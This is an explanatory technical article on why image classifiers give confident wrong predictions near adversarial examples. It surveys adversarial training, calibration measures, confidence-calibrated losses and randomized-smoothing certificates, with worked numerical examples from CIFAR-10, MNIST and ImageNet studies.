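# Over-confident predictions near adversarial examples and the training losses that penalise them

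## What does it mean to be over-confident next to an input that is classified correctly?

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "truck". Modern neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs. Yet a search among pictures that differ only slightly from a correctly classified photograph almost always finds one that the same network puts in a wrong class, often with a probability above 0.9. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. Most defences try to correct the wrong class, while a smaller body of work addresses the high probability assigned to it. *SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) and *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) propose training losses that push predictions near such points toward equal probability for every class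 while preserving the prediction on the original photograph.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, the logit. With C classes and logits z(1), …, z(C), the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(C))]

The probabilities are positive and sum to 1. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, which is called the softmax confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits raises the top probability to 0.87 without changing the order of the classes, so confidence can change considerably while the predicted class stays the same. Equal logits give the uniform prediction, 1/C for every class, which is the lowest confidence a softmax can output.

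Training compares these probabilities with a target distribution q over the classes. The usual measure is the cross-entropy, L = −Σ q(k) log p(k). An ordinary label puts q = 1 on the true class and 0 elsewhere, and the loss reduces to −log p(true): about 0.11 when the true class has probability 0.9, about 0.01 at 0.99, and never quite zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is very simple, as *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) sets out:

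∂L/∂z(k) = p(k) − q(k)

In the example above, with the first class correct, the three derivatives are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. Gradient descent moves the logits in the opposite direction, so the first rises and the other two fall. The derivatives shrink as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, but they never reach zero because no finite logits give a probability of exactly 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that, as a result, higher confidence still lowers the loss after a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly.

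With a soft target, which spreads probability over several classes, the derivative is still prediction minus target, but it reaches zero at finite logits, where the prediction equals the target. For a target of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, that happens when the top logit exceeds each of the others by about 2.1. For a uniform target, the derivatives in the example become 0.33, −0.09 and −0.24, so the largest logit falls and the other two rise until all three are equal. SmoothMix and confidence-calibrated adversarial training both rely on this effect, but apply it at different points and with different strengths.

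Soft targets were widely used before either method. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture* proposed label smoothing, which takes a small share ε of the probability from the true class and divides it equally among all classes. With ε = 0.1 and the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, the true class gets 0.9001 and every other class 0.0001. The resulting loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary cross-entropy and a cross-entropy against the uniform distribution, with weights 1 − ε and ε. Mixup, from the 2017 paper *mixup* by Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, draws two training examples at random and trains on a weighted average of both the images and the labels, so a blend of 70% cat picture and 30% dog picture gets the target 0.7 cat, 0.3 dog. It aims to make predictions change linearly between training examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, mixup cut the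 test error of one network from 5.6% to 4.2%. Label smoothing softens the target by the same amount for every image, while mixup's target depends on where the input lies on a line between two ordinary training images. Mixup does not search for adversarial examples.

### Distance, search and adversarial training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image that made a network output a chosen wrong class, and for every network and image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. Random changes do far less damage. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 (the full range from black to white) left the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Changes found by search, with a standard deviation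 of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero.

Whether a change to an input is "small" depends on how distance is measured, and two measures are common. The L2 norm of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is the ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single entry. A radius means little unless the norm is known, because the same change can have very different L2 and L-infinity norms. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, has 3,072 entries (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), each between 0 and 1. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses an L-infinity limit of 8/255, or about 0.03, for these images. Changing every entry by that amount gives an L2 norm of 1.74, whereas changing one entry from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both norms.

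The standard search is projected gradient descent. It starts from the clean image, or from a random point within the allowed distance ε, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, where training would use the gradient with respect to the network's weights. This gradient shows which way to alter each pixel so that the loss on the true label goes up. The search takes a small step that way, moves the result back to the nearest allowed point if it has gone beyond ε, and repeats. A single step of full size is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. When Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted the iterative search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses came out close together, which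 suggests that the search seldom misses much. But it is no proof. As Robey notes, the loss is generally not a concave function of the change, and nothing guarantees that the search ends at the worst point. (Randomized smoothing, a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, gives a provable radius instead.)

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the network's weights θ solve

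min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the search for a change δ that raises the loss, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the changed image. The label y stays the same, so the model is trained to give the true class full probability at every point within ε of the image. Adversarial training sets no target for points beyond ε, and Stutz and colleagues observe that adversarial examples often turn up just outside that boundary.

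### Calibration

Calling a prediction over-confident requires a standard for how confident it should be. The usual standard is calibration, which requires that a share p of all predictions a classifier makes with confidence p be correct. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of ten predictions, each with confidence 0.7. The classifier is calibrated at that level if seven are correct, but its confidence is 0.3 too high if only four are.

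The expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to predictions with differing confidence. It sorts them into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ over bins of (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose that six of ten predictions have confidence 0.9 and three of the six are right, while the other four have confidence 0.6 and three of the four are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.4 and 0.15, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30. If all ten predictions were in a single bin, their average confidence would be 0.78 and their accuracy 0.6, so the ECE would be only 0.18, because the second group's under-confidence would offset part of the first group's over-confidence. *Noisy-Label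 Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that opposite errors within a bin can hide each other in this way. ECE also doesn't measure how well a classifier tells inputs apart. Pavlovic describes a test set of seven cats, two dogs and a toad. A classifier that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time has an ECE of zero on this set. ECE is still the calibration measure that publications usually report, according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026).

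A network can have a low ECE and still give a wrong class with near-certainty a short distance from every test image, because ECE is an average over the inputs it is computed on, and a normal test set contains no adversarial examples. Computing ECE on adversarial examples alone does not quite solve this. The search for them keeps only points the network gets wrong, so accuracy is zero in every bin and the ECE is just the average confidence. For a ten-class softmax this is at least 10%, and only uniform predictions reach that minimum. Goodfellow and colleagues reported far higher values. At an L-infinity limit of 0.25 on MNIST, which leaves the digits legible, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% on its mistakes. On CIFAR-10, another misclassified 87.15%, with an average confidence of 96.6% on its mistakes.

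Label smoothing and mixup both discourage extreme probabilities. In its review of the calibration literature, *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the techniques used against over-confidence, but it also cites several negative reports on such techniques and notes that these techniques have no direct theoretical link to calibration measures.

### A straight line out of the correct class

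The points (1 − t)·x + t·x′, with t going from 0 to 1, form a straight line from a correctly classified image x to a nearby adversarial example x′. At each step along this line, we can record the probability the network gives to the true class and the probability it gives to the wrong class it predicts at x′.

Local smoothness means that predictions change little when the input changes little. Szegedy and colleagues made explicit the common assumption that a network should give the correct class a high probability within a small enough radius of a training image. If images x and x′ look the same to a person, the probability of the correct class should stay high along the whole path from x to x′, and the probability of a wrong class should stay near zero.

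An over-confident classifier's predictions change very differently along the line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two classes and that the true class's lead in the logits falls at a constant rate from 4 at the start to -6 at the end. The true class has probability 0.98 at the start and 0.82 a quarter of the way along. The two classes are equally probable at 40% of the distance, after which the wrong class's probability rises to 0.73 at the halfway point, 0.97 at three quarters and 0.998 at the end. The network therefore finishes with more confidence in the wrong class than it had in the right one at the start, and its confidence is low only on a short stretch around the crossing.

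Real networks behave much like this. Goodfellow and colleagues traced the ten logits of an MNIST network as they moved an image of a 4 along the fast-gradient-sign direction. The logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the network kept predicting wrong classes over a wide range of distances, with predictions becoming extreme further out. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) builds a training method on the same pattern. It assumes, but does not prove, that the highest score pulls further ahead of the true class's score as the input moves from the clean image to the adversarial one. Jeong and colleagues plotted the two probabilities along such lines for CIFAR-10 images, and report that confidence is usually considerably higher at the adversarial end than at the clean end.

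The classifiers in that last experiment were already smooth, because Jeong and colleagues built them by randomized smoothing. The smoothed confidence of such a classifier is the share of noisy copies of an input that the base network assigns to the most common class. Smoothing limits how fast this share can change with distance, but the classifier can still become over-confident in a wrong class farther from the input. On clean CIFAR-10 test images, the base network assigned an average of 66.4% of the noisy copies to the true class and 24.2% to the strongest wrong class. At adversarial points found within an L2 distance of 2, the figures were 24.3% and 59.5%, and within a distance of 5 they were 10.7% and 82.0%. These averages come from a separate search at each distance, so they do not trace a single path away from each image.

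The right confidence at the far end of the line depends on what the image there shows. An L2 distance of 5 corresponds to changing every entry of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.09, three times the usual L-infinity limit, and the content can change over such distances. Jeong and colleagues show one adversarial image that has come to look like another class, so low confidence in the original class is reasonable. In a second image, the search has only removed some of what made the object recognisable, without replacing it. If a classifier's confidence followed the content of that second image, its confidence in the true class would fall gradually along the line, no other class would take its place, and the prediction would end up near uniform.

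## Why is a network so sure of itself a short distance away?

Researchers have attributed this confidence to four things: the number of pixels in an image, the training loss, the way networks extrapolate beyond their training data, and the targets used in adversarial training. Several of these explanations can hold for the same network, but some have much better evidence than others.

### Many small changes add up

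Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail near correctly classified images because they behave too much like linear models, which are easy to mislead when they have enough inputs. Before 2014, the usual guess was that these failures happened because the networks were extremely non-linear.

A linear model with two classes multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results (plus a constant b) to get a score s = w·x + b. The probability of the first class is 1/(1 + exp(−s)), which is the softmax of two logits that differ by s. A change η to the input shifts the score by w·η. If no entry may change by more than ε, the most damaging choice moves every entry by the full ε in the direction that lowers the score. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the score then falls by

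ε × (|w(1)| + … + |w(n)|) = ε × m × n

The limit ε applies to each entry separately, so it stays the same however many entries there are, but the total shift grows in proportion to their number.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries. If the mean absolute weight is 0.05 and each entry can change by up to the usual limit of 8/255, the score can move by 0.031 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.8, even though each entry contributes only about 0.0016 on average. An image with a score of +2.4, which the model classifies correctly with 92% confidence, then ends up at −2.4, where the model predicts the wrong class with 92% confidence. With the same weights and limit but only the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the score would fall by 1.2, and the model would still predict the right class with about 76% confidence.

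Random changes do little damage because their contributions to the score mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.05 and each of the 3,072 entries moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.09. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on digits with a random step up or down added to every pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, with an average confidence of 97.3% on its mistakes. It did hardly better than the same kind of network trained without noise.

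This argument is a proof for linear models, and experiments confirm it. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of the images wrong after a change of 0.25 per pixel. A linear softmax model for all ten digits misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

The evidence for deep networks is less direct. A single step along the gradient is the best attack only if the network is roughly linear, and such a step fools deep networks most of the time. Their mistakes also resemble those of linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a deep network's adversarial digits to the linear softmax model, and on digits that both models got wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose output for a class is high only near a stored centre point, agreed with the deep network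 on 54.3% of their shared errors.

The RBF network also shows that a classifier can be wrong near the data without being confident. It misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. (The highest probability in a ten-class softmax can't be below 10%, but this network's outputs need not sum to 1.) However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models of this type, every one that resisted the attack had a high training error.

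Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, objected directly to the claim about deep networks. Many networks consist of linear layers and ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t. Such a network divides input space into a finite number of regions and is exactly linear within each, so its slope changes only at the borders. Sotoudeh and Thakur devised an algorithm that finds every border on a line between two inputs. They found that an image and its adversarial example lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. They concluded that this falsifies the core assumption of the linear explanation. They also found that networks trained with DiffAI, a method for provable robustness, were considerably more linear than ordinary ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that too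 much linearity causes the problem.

These results rule out the literal reading, in which one linear piece covers the whole step from the image to the adversarial example. Small effects could still accumulate across several pieces, because the slopes in neighbouring pieces can point in much the same direction. A small perturbation changes a linear function's output a lot only if the function's weights are large enough. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 in the CIFAR-10 example, the score would fall by less than 1. The wrong class's confidence depends on the total fall in the score, regardless of how many linear pieces the step crosses.

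Most rival accounts explain where the errors lie but explain less well why the network is confident there. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time, but proposes instead that the border between two classes is tilted so that it runs close to the data. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, attribute the errors to the geometry of the data. For a simple synthetic dataset, they proved a bound that relates a classifier's error rate to the average distance to the nearest misclassified point. Neither account requires the wrong prediction to be confident. A third account, which *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) includes in its overview, attributes adversarial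 examples to features that predict the class well but that small changes can alter. This would also explain the confidence, because the network has good statistical grounds for answering "dog" if the altered image contains a pattern that goes with "dog" throughout the training set.

### Cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger scores

In the linear example, the size of the weights determines how confident the model is on both sides of the border. Multiplying all the weights and the constant b by 2 doubles every score. The border stays where it was, halfway between the clean image and the altered one, but the model becomes surer of the right class on one side and of the wrong class on the other. Meanwhile, the training loss, which depends only on the clean image, falls steeply:

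| Weights multiplied by | Score of clean image | Loss on clean image | Probability of wrong class at altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.087 | 0.917 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 0.008 | 0.992 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 0.00007 | 0.9999 |

The same holds for any softmax network that classifies all its training images correctly. Scaling up the last layer increases the true class's lead over every other class (its margin), which lowers the loss on every training image without changing any predicted class. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing the margins, but more and more slowly, because the derivative of the loss shrinks roughly as exp(−s). A score s trained on its own would grow without limit, as the logarithm of the number of steps. In practice, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) usually limits the growth.

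As Huang and colleagues explain, the expected value of cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so the loss doesn't reward over-confidence in general. But when a network can classify a finite training set perfectly, it makes no mistakes on that set, so nothing there penalises excessive confidence.

Recent measurements are consistent with this explanation. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked the expected calibration error of a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, over 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images. The error was lowest at about pass 60 and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Training ended with 94.57% accuracy and a calibration error of 3.36%. They also sorted the images by the network's confidence at pass 60. With further training, its confidence on the low-confidence images rose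 nearly to the level of those it had classified confidently from early on. Language models changed in a similar way during fine-tuning on science questions. Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 93.00% to 93.40%, while its calibration error more than doubled, from 2.82% to 6.33%.

Xie and colleagues cut the ResNet's learning rate to a fifth of its value at pass 60, so the smaller steps, as well as the longer training, could have caused the later rise in calibration error. But they saw the same pattern in a vision transformer whose learning rate fell gradually. They also retrained the ResNet with a penalty for departing from the predictions it had made at pass 60. Its calibration error then ended at 0.75%, with an accuracy of 94.69%, so the extra confidence of the network trained without the penalty had not made it more accurate.

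All these measurements come from ordinary test data, where networks are over-confident by a few percentage points. Extending them to nearby adversarial points relies on the scaling argument, which is exact for linear models but only suggestive for deep ones. Huang and colleagues are also cautious about the cause, writing that over-confidence is "hypothesised or empirically observed" to go with overfitting.

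### Ordinary training sets no targets away from the data

The ordinary training loss is a sum over training images, so the network's output on any other input has no effect on it. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with one hidden layer and enough units could represent a function that stays constant around every training image and so resists small changes, but ordinary training does not require this. The network's output between and beyond the training images therefore depends on its architecture and on the weights that gradient descent happens to reach.

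In each linear region, a ReLU network computes its logits as f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row for each class. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that if V has no two identical rows in any region, then for almost every input x, the softmax confidence at the scaled input αx tends to 1 as α grows. They consider this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it.

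The proof uses the fact that the regions are convex and finite in number. A straight ray from the origin can't leave a convex region and come back to it, so it changes region only finitely many times and eventually stays in one. From that point on, every logit changes at a constant rate with α. The class with the fastest-growing logit pulls ahead of all the others, and its lead grows in proportion to the distance. For instance, if the lead over one other class grows by 0.5 per unit of α, then, ignoring constant terms, it is 1 at α = 2, 5 at α = 10 and 10 at α = 20, which gives confidences of 73%, 99.3% and 99.995%. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to recalibrate a trained network, only means that the network reaches these confidences farther from the origin.

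Hein and colleagues also proved that RBF networks behave in the opposite way. Their logits are weighted sums of terms that shrink toward zero with distance from the training points. Far from those points, all the logits are nearly equal and the prediction is close to uniform. Both kinds of network are trained with cross-entropy, so the difference comes from the architecture.

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so α can't grow without limit and the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tested how far it still holds for them by scaling up images of random noise until ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the allowed range, but after Hein and colleagues moved them back into it, at least 98.7% still received a confidence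 above 95%. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found a similar result without scaling. They gave an MNIST network 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise, and it assigned some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them.

The theorem does not by itself explain why a network is confident near a correctly classified image, because it describes a limit along a ray and gives no distance at which confidence becomes high. The ray may cross many more regions after it passes a nearby adversarial example, and the class the network predicts in the limit may not be the one it predicts at that example. Hein and colleagues call adversarial examples a "related but different problem".

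Experiments by Hein and colleagues suggest some connection between over-confidence on noise images and over-confidence on adversarial examples. Their ordinary network had an average confidence of 0.949 on clean CIFAR-10 test images. On adversarial examples within an L-infinity distance of 0.1, about three times the usual limit, the average was 1.000, although the network had trained with weight decay. When they trained a network to make near-uniform predictions around noise images (a method called ACET), its average confidence on adversarial examples fell to 0.633, though it had not trained on any. They found this somewhat unexpected, since the noise images are far from the photographs. The effect was much weaker on MNIST and on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, where the average stayed above 0.85.

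### Adversarial training asks for high confidence across a whole ball

Adversarial training does set a target away from the data, namely full probability for the true class everywhere within ε of a training image (the ε-ball). In the two-class linear model, this means applying cross-entropy to the lowest score in the ball, s − ε × m × n. While that score is negative, training has to raise s or reduce the weights. Once it is positive for every training image, larger weights lower the loss, as in ordinary training. Training then pushes toward high confidence up to the edge of the ball, but not beyond it.

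Stutz and colleagues plotted how adversarially trained networks' probabilities for all ten classes changed along an adversarial direction from each test image. They used the first ten test images of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and the first five of CIFAR-10. The networks had trained with an L-infinity limit of 0.03. Along most of the lines, another class eventually became more probable than the predicted one. Some of these switches happened inside the ball, where training had failed to prevent them, and others happened beyond it, often just past the edge. Confidence was high in both cases. Fifteen images are a small sample, but Stutz and colleagues took them in order rather than choosing them for their curves.

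Error rates over many more images show how abrupt the change can be. Stutz and colleagues attacked 1,000 MNIST test digits and counted only errors made with confidence above a threshold that 99% of correctly classified clean digits pass. The adversarially trained network had an error rate of 1.7% at a limit of 0.3, the one used in training, and 100% at 0.4. The digits themselves can't account for this jump, because MNIST pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 still leaves the ink darker than the background everywhere. The rise was less sudden on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where training had been less successful inside the ball. When the limit doubled from 0.03 to 0.06, the error rate rose from 56.0% to 88.4% on SVHN and from 62.7% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10.

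Stutz and colleagues also followed a straight line between two MNIST test digits, a 2 and a 7. Some pixels are ink in one digit and blank in the other, so the L-infinity distance between the two is close to 1. A ball of radius 0.3 around each digit therefore covers roughly the first and last 30% of the line. If adversarial training generalised to these test digits, the network would predict "2" with high confidence in the first stretch and "7" in the last. Training does not constrain predictions in the middle 40%, where the images are blends that show neither digit clearly. The prediction could change gradually there, passing through low confidence. The adversarially trained network instead stayed highly confident along the whole line, and in similar plots for other pairs the predicted class changed suddenly.

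Adversarial training does not make a network more confident in its mistakes than ordinary training does. In the MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, it reduced the error on adversarial digits to 17.9%, a fifth of its earlier level. The average confidence on the remaining mistakes fell from 97.6% to 81.4%, which is still far too high. Stutz and colleagues argue that a network should not extrapolate high confidence, because no single class is right in every direction from an image.

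They offer this as a hypothesis, and their results support it unevenly. Their confidence-calibrated method uses the same architecture but trains on targets that approach uniform toward the edge of the ball. With this method, the rate of confident errors was 11.9% instead of 100% on MNIST at a limit of 0.4, and 92.4% instead of 93.7% on CIFAR-10 at 0.06. Changing the targets inside the ball therefore prevented most confident errors just outside it for simple digits, but made almost no difference for small colour photographs at twice the training distance.

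## How does a confident wrong point limit the robustness of a correct one?

An ordinary network's softmax confidence doesn't guarantee any distance within which its prediction stays the same, because scaling up the logits can raise confidence without moving the borders between classes. In randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by majority vote over noisy copies of it, the winning class's share of the votes does guarantee such a distance. The guarantee also applies to wrong predictions, so a confident wrong point is surrounded by a region where the prediction stays wrong, which can limit the robustness of a correct point nearby.

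### A majority vote over noisy copies

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier from a base network, which can be any classifier that returns one class per image. To classify an image x, the smoothed classifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry and runs the base network on the result. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and returns the most frequent class. The probability that the base network assigns a noisy copy of x to class c is p_c(x), and the largest of these probabilities, p_A(x), is the smoothed confidence.

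The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image typically has an L2 norm of about 28, but the method can certify only distances below 2. Images with this much noise look very different from ordinary photographs, so Cohen and colleagues train the base network on images with noise of the same σ.

A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same share of votes, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, classifiers with σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 had clean accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44%. Of the three, the classifier with σ = 0.25 had the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 (49%), and the one with σ = 1.0 had the highest at a radius of 3 (12%).

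### From a share of votes to a radius

Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. If class A receives more than half the votes at x, the smoothed classifier predicts A at every point within an L2 distance of

R(x) = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A(x))

For σ = 0.5, vote shares of 60%, 84%, 99% and 99.9% give certified radii of 0.13, 0.50, 1.16 and 1.55.

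The proof asks how quickly class A could lose votes. Moving x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. We know what share of the original cloud lies in the region that the base network assigns to A, but we don't know the region's shape. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible region has a flat border perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A(x)) from x. As x moves toward that border, the share of votes for A falls to

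Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With σ = 0.5 and a share of 84% for A, the border is 0.5 away. A's share falls to 69% after a move of 0.25 towards the border and to 50% after a move of 0.5. Any other region with the same initial share keeps at least as many votes after the same move, so A keeps its majority at any point less than 0.5 away.

The vote shares alone are not enough to prove a larger radius, because the base network might have the worst-case border. For a linear base classifier with two classes, the certified radius is exactly the distance to the border. For neural networks, it is often smaller than that distance. Cohen and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier (σ = 0.25) on images that it classified correctly with a certified radius R. They found adversarial examples within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%.

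The full theorem also uses the runner-up class's share of the votes, p_B, and gives a radius of (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]. The simpler formula assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single class. With σ = 0.5, a top class at 80% and a runner-up at 10%, the full version gives a radius of 0.53 and the simple one 0.42. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) reports that most publications use the simple version. The theorem is still in use, for instance in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026).

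### Estimating the radius from samples

Nobody can compute p_A(x) exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then classify 100,000 new copies and count how many are assigned to that class. From this count they calculate a lower bound that has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true share. If the bound is above one half, it replaces p_A(x) in the formula. Otherwise the procedure abstains. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are assigned to the class, the lower bound is about 89.7%, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63 instead of 0.64.

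The estimate also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is only 99.993%, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5. Plots of certified accuracy therefore drop abruptly to zero at that distance. Certification is also slow. On a single graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. Voráček proposes a procedure that stops sampling as soon as it has enough votes to decide whether an image is robust at a chosen radius.

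### A stable prediction can be wrong

Smoothed confidence is the share of noisy copies that the base network assigns to a class, whatever the softmax probability on each copy. If the base network gives "cat" a softmax probability of 51% and "dog" 49% on every noisy copy, the smoothed confidence in "cat" is 100%. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) compared the two kinds of confidence for networks trained by Cohen and colleagues. Certified radii correlated very little with the networks' prediction scores, and some images with small radii had high scores.

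A wrong prediction can also have a large certified radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class 75% of the votes. With σ = 0.5, every image would get a certified radius of 0.34, including those it gets wrong. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) showed that an attacker can exploit this by making large changes to an image so that it receives both a wrong class and a certificate. The certificate is still valid, because the prediction stays the same around the altered image.

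### Two predictions divide the distance between them

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, gave a shorter proof of the theorem, based on a property that holds for every class and every pair of points. Define

s_c(x) = σ Φ⁻¹(p_c(x))

This score is zero when class c has exactly half the votes, positive when it has more and negative when it has fewer. When x moves by some distance, s_c(x) changes by at most that distance. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) states this property, called 1-Lipschitz continuity, for any σ. It follows from the worst-case formula above. Applying σΦ⁻¹ to the remaining share gives s_A(x) − ‖δ‖, so the score can't fall by more than ‖δ‖. Swapping the two points shows that it can't rise by more than that either.

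Now take a correctly classified image x, whose true class A has a majority, and a point x̃ at distance d where a wrong class B has a majority. At x, the score of class A is R(x). At x̃, class A has at most the votes that B leaves over, a share of 1 − p_B(x̃). Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the score of A there is at most −R(x̃). Between x and x̃ the score therefore falls by at least R(x) + R(x̃), but it can't fall by more than d. Hence

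R(x) + R(x̃) ≤ d

Geometrically, this result means that the ball of radius R(x) around x and the ball of radius R(x̃) around x̃ cannot overlap. Every point in the first ball gets class A and every point in the second gets class B, so the classifier would have to predict both classes at any point they shared.

For σ = 0.5 and d = 1.5, the table shows how much different levels of smoothed confidence at the wrong point limit the robustness of the correct one.

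| Smoothed confidence at x̃ | R(x̃) | Largest possible R(x) | Largest possible p_A(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 | 1.37 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 95.7% |
| 99% | 1.16 | 0.34 | 75% |

At 99%, the wrong point's ball covers more than three quarters of the distance, so the correct class can have at most about 75% of the votes at x. At 99.9%, R(x̃) would be 1.55, so the image x would lie inside that ball and the classifier could not have classified it correctly.

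The proof needs the same noise level σ at both points. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) chooses σ separately for each input, which removes the guarantee that balls with different predictions don't overlap. Its certification procedure therefore stores earlier certified regions and prevents new ones with different predictions from overlapping them. No such overlap arose in the experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where test images in different predicted classes were far enough apart not to limit each other's radii. If nearby points with different predictions do keep radii small, those points must be closer than other test images, and adversarial examples are obvious candidates.

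### What the CIFAR-10 measurements show

Jeong and colleagues argue that such competition is common. Their main evidence is how the votes of a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.5 change as they search for adversarial examples farther from each test image. A vote count has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves every vote the same. To attack smoothed classifiers, Jeong and colleagues therefore use an approximation from Salman and colleagues, which replaces the vote count with softmax probabilities averaged over several noisy copies of the image.

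The first three columns below give their measurements, averaged over the test set. The last two come from applying the inequality to the average share of the strongest wrong class.

| Search distance | Votes for true class | Votes for strongest wrong class | R(x̃) at that share | Largest possible R(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 66.4% | 24.2% | – | – |
| 1 | 47.1% | 37.8% | – | – |
| 2 | 24.3% | 59.5% | 0.12 | 1.88 |
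| 3 | 14.2% | 71.8% | 0.29 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 11.3% | 78.5% | 0.39 | 3.61 |
| 5 | 10.7% | 82.0% | 0.46 | 4.54 |

At distances of 3 or more, the strongest wrong class has more votes on average than the true class has on clean images. Even all the wrong classes combined can't warrant that much confidence if the altered images still show the original object or nothing recognisable, so the measurements are good evidence of over-confidence.

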